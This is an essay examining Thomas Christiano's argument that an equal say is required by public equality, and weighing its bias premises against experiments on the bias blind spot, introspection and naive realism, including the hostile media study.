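# Naive realism, the bias blind spot and the case for an equal say

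## What the public equality argument assumes about how people judge

Political philosophers disagree about why every adult should have the same vote. Many defend democracy by its results, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Democracy* lists many of these, from the protection of basic rights to the claimed absence of substantial famines in democracies with a free press. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, accepts that results matter but argues that an equal share of power is also just in itself. He thinks it is the only way people who disagree about how to run their common affairs can treat one another as equals and show that they do. He made the argument in the article "The Authority of Democracy" (2004) and at greater length in the book *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

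This argument rests partly on Christiano's psychological claim that people judge each other's interests badly and tend to err in their own favour, even when they mean well. Philosophers have mostly debated what would follow if this were true. Testing whether it is true takes experiments, and psychologists have run many on related matters, such as how people see their own biases and what they think is fair when their own money is at stake. The question concerns anyone who chooses rules or values that will govern others (a "value-setter"). Legislators do this, and so do the staff of an AI company when they decide how a system with millions of users should behave.

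### The argument in steps

In outline, the argument runs as follows.

1. Everyone's interests matter equally, so a just society advances them equally.
2. A society must do this in a way its members can see. Christiano calls this the principle of public equality.
3. People live in different circumstances, disagree about justice, make mistakes, and judge with a bias towards their own interests.
4. So nobody can confirm equal treatment just by inspecting laws and policies, because any verdict on them is open to dispute and probably biased as well.
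5. People can see, however, whether a procedure gives each of them the same power over the decision.
6. So when a society has to settle on common rules, only an equal say treats its members as equals in a way that all of them can see.

The starting point about equal interests rests on a view of persons, which Mladenović (2015) sets out in twelve lines in *Public Equality, Democracy and Justice*. On this view, human beings can recognise, appreciate and create things of value. This capacity gives each of them a special status, and a person's well-being consists in exercising it happily. Justice treats like cases alike, and there are no relevant differences between persons, so each person's well-being has the same claim. Mladenović finds the premise that there are no relevant differences the weakest. Christiano defends it by considering people before adulthood, when differences in productive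 talent have yet to appear, but Mladenović objects that a violinist can be rich and famous at five. Experiments on bias could not settle this dispute.

Christiano introduces the principle of public equality, the distinctive part of the argument, with an example about a debt. A debtor pays what he owes straight into the creditor's bank account on the agreed day and says nothing. The creditor has had so many transactions that he cannot tell whether the money has come, so he rings up to ask for it. If the debtor had handed over the cash in person, the creditor would have had the same money and would also have known it. Christiano holds that the debtor did justice either way, but that the silent transfer falls short as a matter of justice, not just of good manners. Mladenović adds a case in which a court tries a man in secret and in his absence for an offence that he committed but cannot remember.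 The verdict is correct, but he has no way of knowing that.

The publicity requirement is fairly modest. People don't have to notice that their society treats them as equals, as long as they could find out with reasonable effort. The requirement also applies less strictly in private life. Mladenović objected that friends can treat each other justly without publicity, and Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, agreed. He wrote that publicity matters most among strangers, who know little about one another, whereas friends and family can rely on what they know of each other's interests. This concession is sensible, but it makes the factual assumption that people who are close know what is good for each other.

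Estlund (2009), in *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, sketches the rest of the reasoning much as above, although he doubts that equal votes are the only way to convey equal regard. Citizens could not be expected to examine a mass of political decisions and agree on whether they are fair, so Christiano looks for the visible sign of equal regard in the procedure. By an equal say he means equal votes, equal opportunities to take part in discussion, an equal right to stand for office and, more contentiously, equal resources for bargaining.

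This equal say has limits. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, explains that public equality also supports liberal rights and an economic minimum, so an assembly has no authority when it votes away the core of someone's liberal or democratic rights. The argument applies most clearly to what he calls a common world, a group in which nearly all the fundamental interests of each member depend on nearly all those of every other, so that everyone has a roughly equal stake. He treats this as a sufficient condition and leaves room for other cases, though a firm and its customers are far from the clearest case.

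### How judgment leans towards the person judging

Christiano calls the conditions in step 3 the facts of judgment: diversity, disagreement, fallibility and cognitive bias. Diversity means that people have different talents and grow up in different cultures, so different things are good for them. Fallibility means that people can be wrong about moral questions as well as factual ones. Disagreement follows from the other facts, even among people who all accept that everyone's interests count equally.

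Of these assumptions, the argument depends most on bias. If people often misjudged each other's interests but their mistakes were random, a small group of rulers would misjudge everybody, themselves included, and no one outside the group would have a special reason to worry. But if people's mistakes tend to favour themselves, the people in power will tend to come out ahead, and everyone else can predict it.

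In "The Authority of Democracy" Christiano describes two ways this happens: people assume that others' interests resemble their own, and they feel harms to themselves more than harms to others. The review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise describes a bias in how people interpret interests and a bias in the value they assign to their own. Either bias can occur without the other. Suppose every member of a town council drives to work. When they redesign a street, they may assume that the residents want a quick journey because they want one themselves. Or they may know that the residents mind the noise and still treat ten minutes of their own delay as more serious. A survey of the residents would correct the mistaken assumption but might not change how the council weighs its own delay against the noise.

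On Christiano's account, none of this has to be intentional, and the councillors may be trying hard to be fair. In his 2015 replies, he attributes bias to limited experience and limited powers of inference. His example is that for a long time people did not think free-wheeling sexual talk in an office could intimidate the women who worked there. He allows that many of those who talked that way cared little about women's equality. But he thinks a society of people devoted to freedom and equality could have made the same mistake, because it took decades to work out the concept of sexual harassment and to learn what such talk did to people.

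Christiano argues from the facts of judgment that each person has three interests in having their own judgment count. He calls them fundamental, meaning that a person is unlikely to enjoy much well-being of any kind unless these interests are met.

The interest in correcting the biases of others follows directly from the psychology. If others decide without hearing from a person, they will probably misread or underweigh what matters to her, so she needs to be able to say what is good for her and have it affect the decision. The interest in being at home in the world is an interest in living among arrangements that make sense to her and leave room for her own plans. Biased rulers would tend to build a world that suits themselves, which threatens this interest too, though she might also feel out of place in a world that unbiased rulers had arranged without asking her. The interest in equal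 standing is an interest in having her fellow citizens recognise her as their moral equal.

In his 2015 case for equal standing, Christiano assumed that rational people fully accept the facts of disagreement and cognitive bias. He argued that a person whom the procedure excludes therefore has good reason to conclude that the others are not taking her interests into account. Exclusion is an insult partly because everyone knows that people tend to favour themselves when nobody checks their judgment. If this bias turned out to be rare or slight, excluded people would lose one of their best reasons for seeing their exclusion as contempt.

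### Five premises, and what would count for or against them

Christiano offers little data for any of this. He bases his claim that people are fallible on common sense and on how widespread controversy is. When so many thoughtful people disagree about justice, he reasons, many of them must be wrong. This is a reasonable argument that people make mistakes, but it does not show that they are biased, since people whose mistakes were random would disagree just as much.

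In a 2015 reply to a commentator who had pressed the subject, Christiano called cognitive bias and the need to correct it one of the "cornerstones" of his argument, and agreed that much more had to be said about it. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the argument makes another empirical claim, that any process which denies people an equal say will set back their interests. Christiano answers that this claim rests on features of human nature and society so deep that philosophers need not worry much about imaginary worlds without them. If the features are that deep, they ought to show up in experiments.

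The psychological part of the case has five premises. Evidence for one may not be evidence for the others, so it helps to ask what a researcher would have to find to support each one.

**The own-interest premise** is that people understand their own interests better than they understand the interests of others. The premise has to be comparative because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes public equality as starting from the idea that people have fallible and biased understandings of their own interests as well as other people's, and in the office example Christiano grants that the women themselves may not have had a clear idea of what the talk was doing to them. Evidence that people are poor judges of their own good therefore does not undermine the premise, provided that others judge it worse. Studies would support the premise if they showed that people forecast what will turn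 out well for them more accurately than a spouse, an official or a statistical model can. A model that regularly made more accurate forecasts than they did would count heavily against it.

If researchers treat a person's stated preferences as the correct answer and then ask who predicts them best, the person is almost certain to win. As Mladenović explains, Christiano's idea of well-being requires that a life reflect the person's own idea of the good and that living by that idea help the person to flourish. Stated preferences are mainly evidence of the first requirement. Most studies of how well people predict one another still use them, because flourishing is so hard to measure, and so they test something a little narrower than the premise.

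**The projection premise** is that people interpret others' interests on the model of their own. To test it, a researcher must compare what the judge wants, what the judge thinks the other person wants, and what the other person actually wants. If Anna rates a quiet street at 8 out of 10, Ben rates it at 4, and Anna guesses that he would say 6, her error is two points towards her own rating. One such guess doesn't establish projection, but errors that lean towards the judge's own rating across many pairs of people would. Evenly scattered errors would count against the premise, and so would errors that exaggerated the differences between the judge and other people, as a stereotype might.

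Some projection is sensible. Someone who knows nothing about a stranger can reasonably start from herself, since she is at least one example of a human being. The argument depends on people projecting too much, or continuing to project after they have better information. The best-known related laboratory finding is the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how far others share their own choices or views. It bears on the premise only where the researchers compared the estimates with the true figures. If they found only that people who like something think it is more popular than people who dislike it do, the participants may have been drawing a fair conclusion from the little they knew.

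**The discounting premise** is that people give harms to others less weight than harms to themselves. They may do this even when they know exactly what the other person stands to lose. The natural way to test the premise is to keep the harm the same, change only who suffers it, and ask people how bad it is or what would be a fair price for avoiding it. The premise gains support if people judge the same loss to be smaller when it falls on somebody else. It counts against the premise if they weigh the two equally or are more careful with other people's losses than with their own.

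Selfish choices in studies of this kind are weak evidence for Christiano's claim, which is about judgment. A person who keeps the larger share of some money while admitting that an even split would be fair has judged accurately and then acted on self-interest. Stronger evidence would be people with a stake in the outcome sincerely calling a division fair when they would call it unfair if they had no stake.

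**The sincerity premise** is that these biases operate without any intention to favour oneself, so good faith does not remove them. In the most relevant experiments, researchers pay people to be accurate, explain the bias to them and ask them to set it aside. If their judgments are still biased, the premise looks strong. If the bias disappears once people try, it came from carelessness or self-interest. A society could then deal with much of it by choosing conscientious rulers and holding them to their duty, and value-setters who want to do right would have much less reason to distrust their own judgment.

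**The correction premise** is that people need an equal say to protect their interests against the biases of others. It is only partly psychological. It combines an empirical claim, that having power over decisions protects people where other safeguards fail, with a moral claim, that this power should be equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that African Americans secured many more benefits from the state after they regained the vote in 1965. This is evidence that votes protect people, but it compares voting with not voting. A closer test would compare an equal share of power with substitutes such as a public hearing or a good opinion survey. Estlund disputes the moral claim, and so does *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* (2020), which argues that a two-stage scheme with unequal votes could also meet Christiano's conditions.

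An equal say might correct for bias in two ways, even though the people who receive it are biased too. First, each person presses the interests they know best, so their biases counteract each other without anyone having to become more objective. Second, Christiano thinks that citizens come to understand justice and each other's interests better by arguing about them. An experiment could find one of these effects without the other. If only the first occurs, the case for votes is stronger than the case for discussion, and a consultation would give little protection if the value-setters could ignore what they heard.

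### Where naive realism and the bias blind spot fit

Two ideas from social psychology seem to fit this argument well. Naive realism, which is unrelated to the theory of perception of the same name, is the assumption that one sees things as they are, so that those who disagree must be uninformed, irrational or biased. The bias blind spot is the tendency to rate oneself as less subject to biases than other people. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) links the two. Someone who thinks her own view is simply what the facts support will look for an explanation when others disagree, and the one that comes to mind most easily is that they are biased.

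Naive realism and the bias blind spot concern how people perceive bias, not whether they misjudge other people's interests. In a footnote to *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) set aside the long-running dispute over what counts as a bias, because their concern is whether people think themselves less susceptible than others. A councillor could be wrong to think herself less biased than her colleagues and still have an accurate idea of what the residents want, while another could admit to many biases and get the residents wrong every time. So neither idea is direct evidence for the projection premise or the discounting premise, although both seem to fit them.

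These findings bear much more closely on the sincerity premise. If people search their own minds for bias and honestly find none, good faith will not lead them to correct for it. This also gives some support to the correction premise, since someone else has to prompt the correction.

Research on the bias blind spot also raises a difficulty for Christiano. In a passage on public equality from his book, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he describes a society in which each citizen "can acknowledge fallibility and cognitive bias" in their own thinking about interests and justice. A citizen can claim an equal say for herself just by noticing that other people are biased, but to see why she owes them an equal say, she has to suspect that she is biased too. If the research is right, people find that much harder.

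## The bias blind spot experiments: seeing bias in others and not in oneself

Pronin and colleagues first demonstrated the bias blind spot in 2002. Their samples were small and made up mostly of Stanford students. Other researchers have since repeated the work with many more people, and they agree that the effect exists but disagree about its size and cause.

### Three surveys

In the first survey, 24 students on a Stanford psychology course read short descriptions of eight biases as homework. One was the self-serving bias, in which people take credit for their successes and blame their failures on circumstances. Another was letting one's own interests influence one's view of the greater good. The descriptions used the words "effect" and "tendency" instead of "bias", which presumably made the tendencies easier to admit to. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed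 each tendency, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). On average, they rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75, and they rated themselves lower on all eight biases.

The students may have been right, since Stanford selects its students heavily and they may reason better than the average American. So the next year the researchers asked 30 students on the same course to compare themselves with the average member of their own class. The gap shrank to 0.80 points (5.05 against 5.85) and was statistically reliable for only four of the eight biases. But this smaller gap is harder to defend, because the members of a class can't, on average, be less biased than the class average.

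The second survey also asked about three other faults: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these (5.68 against 5.05), though with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Pronin and colleagues had predicted that the gap would vanish for these faults because people notice them. Someone who puts off writing an essay knows she is doing it, and someone who misses a deadline learns that her estimate was too optimistic. By contrast, an interviewer who thinks better of a candidate because he is handsome doesn't notice his looks affecting her judgment. She just thinks he is a good candidate. If a colleague does the same, she can compare his enthusiasm with the candidate's answers and may conclude that he is biased.

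For the third survey, the researchers asked 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport to rate themselves against that day's average traveller. They too claimed to be less biased on the original eight items, but did not claim to be better on procrastination, public speaking and planning. The researchers also used a longer list of sixteen biases, and had six psychology students judge how aware people usually become of each one. The travellers claimed an advantage of 0.53 points on the eight biases that people seldom notice and 0.04 points on the eight that people usually notice.

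Vanity could explain these figures about as well as unawareness. The travellers claimed an advantage of 0.61 points on the biases that the six judges had rated as more embarrassing, and none on the milder ones. The embarrassing biases were mostly the ones that people seldom notice. Only two of the sixteen biases broke that pattern, so the researchers gave up trying to separate the two explanations statistically. They suggest that the two work together: people who notice a fault in themselves either get rid of it or decide that everybody has it and that it is forgivable. That is plausible, but the surveys alone can't rule out that people were simply flattering themselves.

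### Denying a bias that one has just shown

In the next study, the researchers asked 91 Stanford students to rate themselves against other Stanford students on three good traits (dependability, objectivity and consideration for others) and three bad ones (snobbery, deceptiveness and selfishness). Overall, 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80 per cent of people rate themselves this way, and the researchers asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24 per cent) thought such measures would be less flattering than their own ratings. Another 63 per cent thought their own ratings were accurate, and 13 per cent thought they had been too modest.

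The researchers had described the effect as common and made it clear that they wanted to know whether the ratings were accurate, so a student who wished to please them would have admitted that their own ratings were biased.

In the last study, 20 pairs of strangers took what they believed was a test of social intelligence, matching 18 photographs to 18 self-descriptions. The scores were fictitious. The experimenter told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had got 14 right, which put them in the 80th percentile, and told the other that they had got 6 right, which put them in the 30th. Both then rated the test's validity on a seven-point scale. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the person with the high score rated the test more valid, and the average ratings in those pairs were 4.53 for the high scorers and 2.13 for the low scorers. The experimenter then gave both people a description of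 the self-serving bias, showed them each other's scores and ratings, and asked how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On average, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

Nearly all of this gap came from the people who had "succeeded". They rated the influence at 5.00 for their unsuccessful partners and 3.67 for themselves, while those who had "failed" gave almost equal figures (3.60 and 3.40). Bias is easier to see in someone who complains about a test they failed than in someone who praises a test they passed. If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, people who have done well under a set of rules will tend to hear complaints about the rules as excuses. But the finding rests on 15 pairs of students, and nobody in the study judged a partner who had got the same score and reached the same opinion. Some of the gap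 may therefore come from disagreement rather than from the difference between oneself and other people.

### The introspection illusion

Pronin's main explanation is the introspection illusion, people's tendency to trust their own inner search for bias although bias mostly works outside awareness. She sets it out in "The Introspection Illusion", a chapter in Zanna's *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (2009). On her account, people who wonder whether they have been biased look inward for a biased thought or motive, find none, and conclude that they were not biased. They pay little attention to what they did. When they judge someone else, they look at what that person did and give little weight to that person's introspection.

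A mundane explanation for this difference is that people can inspect their own thoughts but nobody else's. Pronin and Kugler tested this in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007). They gave participants the same kind of fake test, told all of them that they had done badly, and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was any good. Other participants, the observers, saw each test-taker's score and verdict on the test, and half of them also heard the recording. Observers thought the test-takers more biased than the test-takers thought themselves, and hearing the recording made no difference. Most of the observers accepted the recordings as genuine, but they didn't treat another person's thoughts as evidence of whether that person was biased.

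The observers judged bias by the test-takers' behaviour. The more harshly a test-taker had judged the test, the more biased the observers thought that person was, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The test-takers' opinions of their own bias were almost unrelated to how harsh they had been. Only 3 of the 27 showed any awareness, while thinking aloud, that they might be biased.

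Pronin and Kugler also asked students what would count as bias in particular situations. In one, a roulette wheel has landed on red four times running, and the students could define bias as thinking that black must be due or as placing an unusually large bet on black. When the question was about themselves, 68 per cent defined bias as the thought, compared with 42 per cent when it was about a woman called Linda.

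Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005), in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, asked 127 Cornell University students to judge whether a set of flattering trait ratings was biased, and then asked how they had decided. Those judging themselves reported more introspection than those judging another student (5.38 against 4.39 on a nine-point scale) and less reliance on general ideas about how people behave (4.60 against 5.74). The students conceded more bias in ratings people might make in general than in a particular set someone had just made, and they conceded the least in ratings they had just made themselves. Another 99 students showed the same pattern when predicting their own futures. People can inspect a judgment they have just made, and they usually find nothing wrong with it.

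People do acknowledge that they might be biased when they notice a feeling that suggests it. In an experiment that Pronin's chapter describes, students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20 per cent from the admission scores of applicants from the northeastern United States. Nearly all of them opposed it, wherever they came from. But the plan also annoyed the students from the Northeast, who took their annoyance as a sign that they might be biased. The experimenter told some of them that the questionnaire's purple paper had been irritating people, and these students rated themselves as less biased than the other northeasterners did. An official may therefore allow for self-interest that she feels, but if she has never needed a bus, she will have no such feeling to alert her when she cuts a bus route.

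When people notice their own stake in a question, they may count it as a qualification. Ehrlinger and colleagues asked 75 Cornell athletes to imagine a committee deciding whether to open the varsity team's weight room to students who played in the university's internal leagues. Varsity athletes thought that being a varsity athlete would help a committee member see the issue clearly, and that playing in the internal leagues would cloud a member's view. The internal-league players thought the opposite. Each group was probably partly right, since Christiano's own-interest premise implies that people with a stake know things that outsiders don't. The students went wrong mainly in granting this only to their own side.

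It is less clear how much of the blind spot introspection explains. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 404 people in Canada and the United States the same sort of question about how they had judged themselves and others. Participants reported relying more on behaviour than on introspection in both cases, although the difference was smaller when they judged themselves. The extra weight they gave to introspection in their own case accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the size of the blind spot. This seriously weakens the idea that introspection is the main cause. But the study relied on people's reports of how they had reached a judgment, and if the theory is right, such reports are not very trustworthy. The experiment with the recordings doesn't have this weakness.

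### How large the gap is, and compared with whom

Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated the surveys and the trait-rating study with students in Hong Kong and Americans recruited online. They registered their plans before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Among the 969 people in the repeated surveys, the gap between ratings of self and others had an effect size of 1.00, meaning the average gap was as large as the typical spread of gaps between people. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. Only 21 per cent of the Hong Kong students and 18 per cent of the Americans admitted bias in their trait ratings, close to the original 24 per cent. The comparison is slightly inexact because the original figure left out people who had not rated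 themselves above average.

In the larger samples, people also claimed to suffer less than others from procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy, with an effect size of 0.34. The original study did not find this gap, probably because its Stanford class was too small. The gap was clearly smaller than the one for biases, so being unaware of a fault still seems to matter.

Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, turned the surveys into a 14-question scale that measures how strongly a person shows the effect. Each question describes a bias, and the score is the average difference between the ratings people give others and themselves. People who rated themselves less biased than others on one question tended to do so on the rest, and those who retook the test eight days later got similar scores (a correlation of 0.80). Of 661 Americans, 85 per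 cent showed the blind spot, and one person reliably showed the opposite. Mandel and colleagues later used the same 14 questions and found a much smaller gap.

| Study | Participants | Compared themselves with | Scale | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronin and colleagues, first survey | 24 students | average American | 1–9 | 1.4 |
| Pronin and colleagues, second survey | 30 students | average classmate | 1–9 | 0.8 |
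| Chandrashekar and colleagues, Hong Kong | 45 students | average student at their university | 1–9 | 0.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, largest sample | 621 Americans | average American | 1–9 | 1.8 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | 661 Americans | average American | 1–7 | 1.5 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | 653 Canadians and Americans | average survey respondent | 1–7 | 0.5 |
| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | 404 Canadians and Americans | average survey respondent | 1–7 | 0.5 |

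The gap between the bias people see in others and the bias they see in themselves is about twice as large, or more, when they compare themselves with the average American as when they compare themselves with people in their own position. The samples differ in other ways, so the comparison group may not fully explain the difference. But much of the larger gap seems to reflect a low opinion of the public in general.

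Mandel and colleagues think the questions produce much of the effect. Participants typically read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people, and are then asked whether the average person shows it. Anyone who trusts the researchers will say yes, but can't infer from the finding that they show it themselves. As evidence, Mandel and colleagues cite their first experiment, in which 74 per cent of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, 50 per cent rated themselves above it, and ratings of others varied less than ratings of oneself. This evidence is fairly weak. A blind spot with any cause would put more of the ratings of others above the midpoint, and self-ratings would naturally vary more because people know more about themselves than about an average respondent.

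The first Stanford survey supports their case better, because the students also rated one of their parents and thought the parent about as unbiased as themselves. If people were blind only to their own biases, they ought to have seen plenty in their parents. Pronin and colleagues attributed this to reluctance to claim superiority over a family member. They had also worried about wording, and from the second survey onwards they wrote that "some people", rather than "people", show each tendency. The gap shrank but remained. Wording also doesn't easily explain the experiment with the recordings, in which test-takers and observers judged the same opinion of the same test. The effect therefore seems real, but the questionnaires probably exaggerate it.

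### Intelligence and expertise

West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot*, tested whether people with higher cognitive ability have smaller blind spots, using classic reasoning errors from the psychology of judgment. Their blind spots were not smaller, and if anything were larger. People without a blind spot were also no less prone to the errors.

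Later results are mixed. Mandel and colleagues also found larger blind spots among abler people, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments, but for different reasons. In the first experiment abler people rated themselves as less biased, and in the second they rated others as more biased. Scopelliti and colleagues found weak relations that mostly ran the other way. Participants who had more education or did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers had somewhat smaller blind spots, while scores on a broad test of decision-making weren't reliably related to the size of the blind spot. These results suggest that intelligence doesn't protect people from the blind spot, but they don't clearly show that it makes the blind spot larger.

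Jonah Lehrer's *New Yorker* article "Why smart people are stupid" made more of this finding, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, complained that he had misread the research. West and colleagues had noted, however, that people with higher cognitive ability are less prone to most of the reasoning errors psychologists study. One exception is myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence and produce arguments in favour of what one already thinks. Stanovich and colleagues (2013) reported that its strength has very little to do with intelligence. A panel of clever people setting values would make fewer logical errors than most people but might be just as partial to its own opinions.

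Professional expertise doesn't seem to help much either. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, cites research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies swayed other doctors but not themselves. Mandel and colleagues cite similar findings that forensic experts regard bias as a problem in their field but see much less of it in their own work. The introspection account would predict this, because medical training doesn't teach doctors how gifts affect their own prescribing.

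### Warnings and training

Telling people about a bias does little. The Stanford students read a description of the better-than-average effect just after showing it, and most denied that they had. The Hong Kong students were taking a social psychology class and knew about biases of this kind, but still thought themselves less biased than their fellow students. Pronin concludes in her review that warnings in general have had limited success. She suspects that people who hear about a bias assume they would feel it if they had it.

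If people overlook their own biases because they trust introspection, training should teach them to distrust it. Pronin and Kugler tried this by having students read an article, supposedly from the journal *Science*, about experiments in which people acted on cues they had not noticed and then misreported their reasons. Other students read an unrelated scientific article. All of them then rated their own biases and those of their classmates in what they thought was a separate study. Students who had read about the limits of introspection showed no blind spot, while the others showed the usual one.

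This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it is modest. The students changed how they rated themselves shortly after reading, but a person can call herself as biased as everyone else without judging any better. Pronin listed as an open question whether this kind of teaching leads people to correct their biases as well as admit them.

The blind spot may itself make bias harder to correct. Scopelliti and colleagues found that people who scored higher on their bias blind spot scale gave less weight to other people's advice and gained less from training designed to reduce a different bias. These people feel the least need of advice but do not necessarily need it most, since the score barely tracks decision-making ability. Mandel and colleagues are more sceptical, and say that if the effect comes mainly from how researchers ask their questions, effort spent on curing it should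 go elsewhere.

### A gap does not show who is biased

The gap between people's ratings of their own bias and their ratings of other people's does not measure how biased they are. Suppose a committee has ten officials whose true bias could be scored from 1 to 9. Five score 3 and five score 7, so the average is 5. On a questionnaire, all ten rate themselves 4 and the average member 6, so each shows a blind spot of two points. The five who score 3 are right that they are less biased than average, and they even overstate their own bias by a point. The five who score 7 are more biased than average and understate their own bias by three points.

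It also doesn't show where the error lies. Self-ratings averaging 4 and ratings of the committee averaging 6 can't both be correct, because both describe the same ten people. If the true average were 6, the officials would be rating the committee accurately and underrating their own bias. If it were 4, they would be right about themselves on average and overrating one another's bias. If it were 2, they would be overrating both. Pronin writes in her review that the blind spot sometimes comes mainly from denying one's own biases and sometimes mainly from exaggerating other people's. Only the denial bears on whether a value-setter acting in good faith will overlook her own bias.

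The arithmetic is a bit more informative for the trait ratings. Of the 91 students, at most 46 could belong to the better half. Since 79 claimed to be better than average, at least 33 were wrong. Sixty of the 79 stood by their ratings or thought them too modest. At least 14 of those 60 must have been wrong, but as many as 46 may have been right. Nobody measured how considerate or snobbish the students really were, so we can't tell which ones were right. Even the minimum of 14 depends on taking "average" to mean the middle student. If a few students were extremely snobbish, most of the others could be less snobbish than the mean.

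Researchers have to measure the bias itself to find out who is right. Mandel and colleagues did this for six biases in their second experiment. For five of them, the size of a person's blind spot did not predict how strongly they showed the bias. The exception was the halo effect, in which a good impression in one respect leads to better judgments in others. People who claimed a larger advantage over others in avoiding this effect did show it less.

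### What follows for good faith

The blind spot experiments support half of the sincerity premise, that people can favour themselves without meaning to. People who had just shown a bias looked for it in themselves, often with a description of it in front of them, and mostly reported that it wasn't there. The recordings make it hard to believe that they were all knowingly defending their own interests, although the test-takers knew they were being recorded.

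The experiments did not test whether good faith removes the bias. The Stanford researchers did not ask the students to rate the test again after reading about the self-serving bias, and did not pay anyone for accuracy. They measured whether people admitted a bias, not whether they corrected it. Someone might deny having been biased and still take more care the next time, or admit to every bias on the list and carry on as before.

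The experiments fit better with another part of Christiano's view, that citizens can acknowledge their own bias. Students in the Stanford surveys rated their own bias at just over 5 on a scale where 5 meant "somewhat". They resisted the idea that they were as biased as everyone else, or that a particular judgment they had just made was biased. So a citizen thinking about voting rights in advance has the easier admission to make, that her judgment probably goes wrong in ways she doesn't notice. An official defending a decision she has just made would have to admit that this decision was biased, which is harder. This is a reason to settle in advance who can check the official, rather than let her decide when she needs checking. It doesn't yet show that the check has to be an equal vote.

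The experiments do not test the projection and discounting premises, because participants judged things such as their own traits and futures, the validity of a test and standard reasoning problems. The closest they come is an item on Scopelliti and colleagues' scale that describes the tendency to underestimate how strongly other people feel. Participants rated themselves at 4.19 and the average American at 5.32. They believed they do this less than most Americans, but they could have given the same answers even if everyone judged other people's feelings perfectly.

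## Naive realism: treating those who disagree as biased

In the study with the fake test of social intelligence, disagreement itself may have made the partners look biased, and naive realism is a theory of how that happens. Gustav Ichheiser described an early version of the idea in 1949, when he wrote that people attribute others' different views of the world to some intellectual or moral defect that stops them from seeing it as it is. Lee Ross, one of the psychologists behind the bias blind spot surveys, developed the idea with Andrew Ward in "Naive Realism in Everyday Life" (1996).

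### Three assumptions

Ross and Ward attribute three assumptions to people in general:

1. I see things as they are.
2. Other reasonable people who have the same information will see them as I do.
3. People who don't see them as I do must be uninformed, irrational or biased.

People can act on these assumptions without stating them. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, gives the example of someone who has learned that colours depend on the human senses but still responds to a yellow kitchen as if the yellow were in the room itself. That does little harm, but people have much the same confidence that they see a war or an admissions policy as it really is.

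The third assumption follows from the other two by elimination. If a person thinks the facts dictated her own response, they can't explain why somebody else responded differently, so she looks for the explanation in the other person. The kindest one is that he lacks information, so she expects to settle the matter by telling him. If he hears her out and still disagrees, she needs a less kind explanation. For this reason, Ross thought people put too much faith in dialogue between enemies. Each side expects to explain how things really are, as the Association for Psychological Science reported in *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, and concludes that the others are biased when they remain unconvinced.

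People often disagree because they have different things in mind. Gilovich found in 1990 that the false consensus effect was stronger for questions that leave room for interpretation, such as whether one has trouble controlling one's temper, than for questions such as whether one prefers watching football or basketball. Two people who disagree about whether a rule is fair may likewise be picturing different cases. If neither notices, each will think the other has misjudged the case she herself is picturing.

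### One set of news reports, slanted both ways

The best-known evidence for naive realism comes from an experiment Ross helped run about a decade before he and Ward set out the theory. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) began with the puzzle of why partisans, who usually find support for their side in mixed evidence, often complain that the news is against them. In 1979, for example, Lord, Ross and Lepper had given supporters and opponents of capital punishment the same two studies, which had opposite findings on whether it deters crime. Each side accepted the study it liked and criticized the other, and the two sides ended up further apart.

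Three days before the 1980 presidential election, the researchers telephoned 160 registered voters. Two thirds thought the media had generally been fair. Of those who saw a bias, 89 per cent thought it ran against their own candidate. After the election the researchers asked supporters of Carter and Reagan to rate particular articles, and found no general tendency to see them as hostile. Few of these supporters felt strongly about either candidate, and by then most had lost interest in the election. People seem to see coverage as hostile only when they care about the issue.

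The researchers then chose an issue that people cared a great deal about. In September 1982, after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps. American television reported at length on how far Israel was responsible. Within about six weeks the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, some of them through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned 22 per cent of the responsibility for the massacre to Israel and the pro-Arab students 57 per cent. The students watched the same 36 minutes of network news, usually in mixed groups of 6 to 12, and then filled in a questionnaire.

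| Average answer | Pro-Israeli (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Editors' own views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

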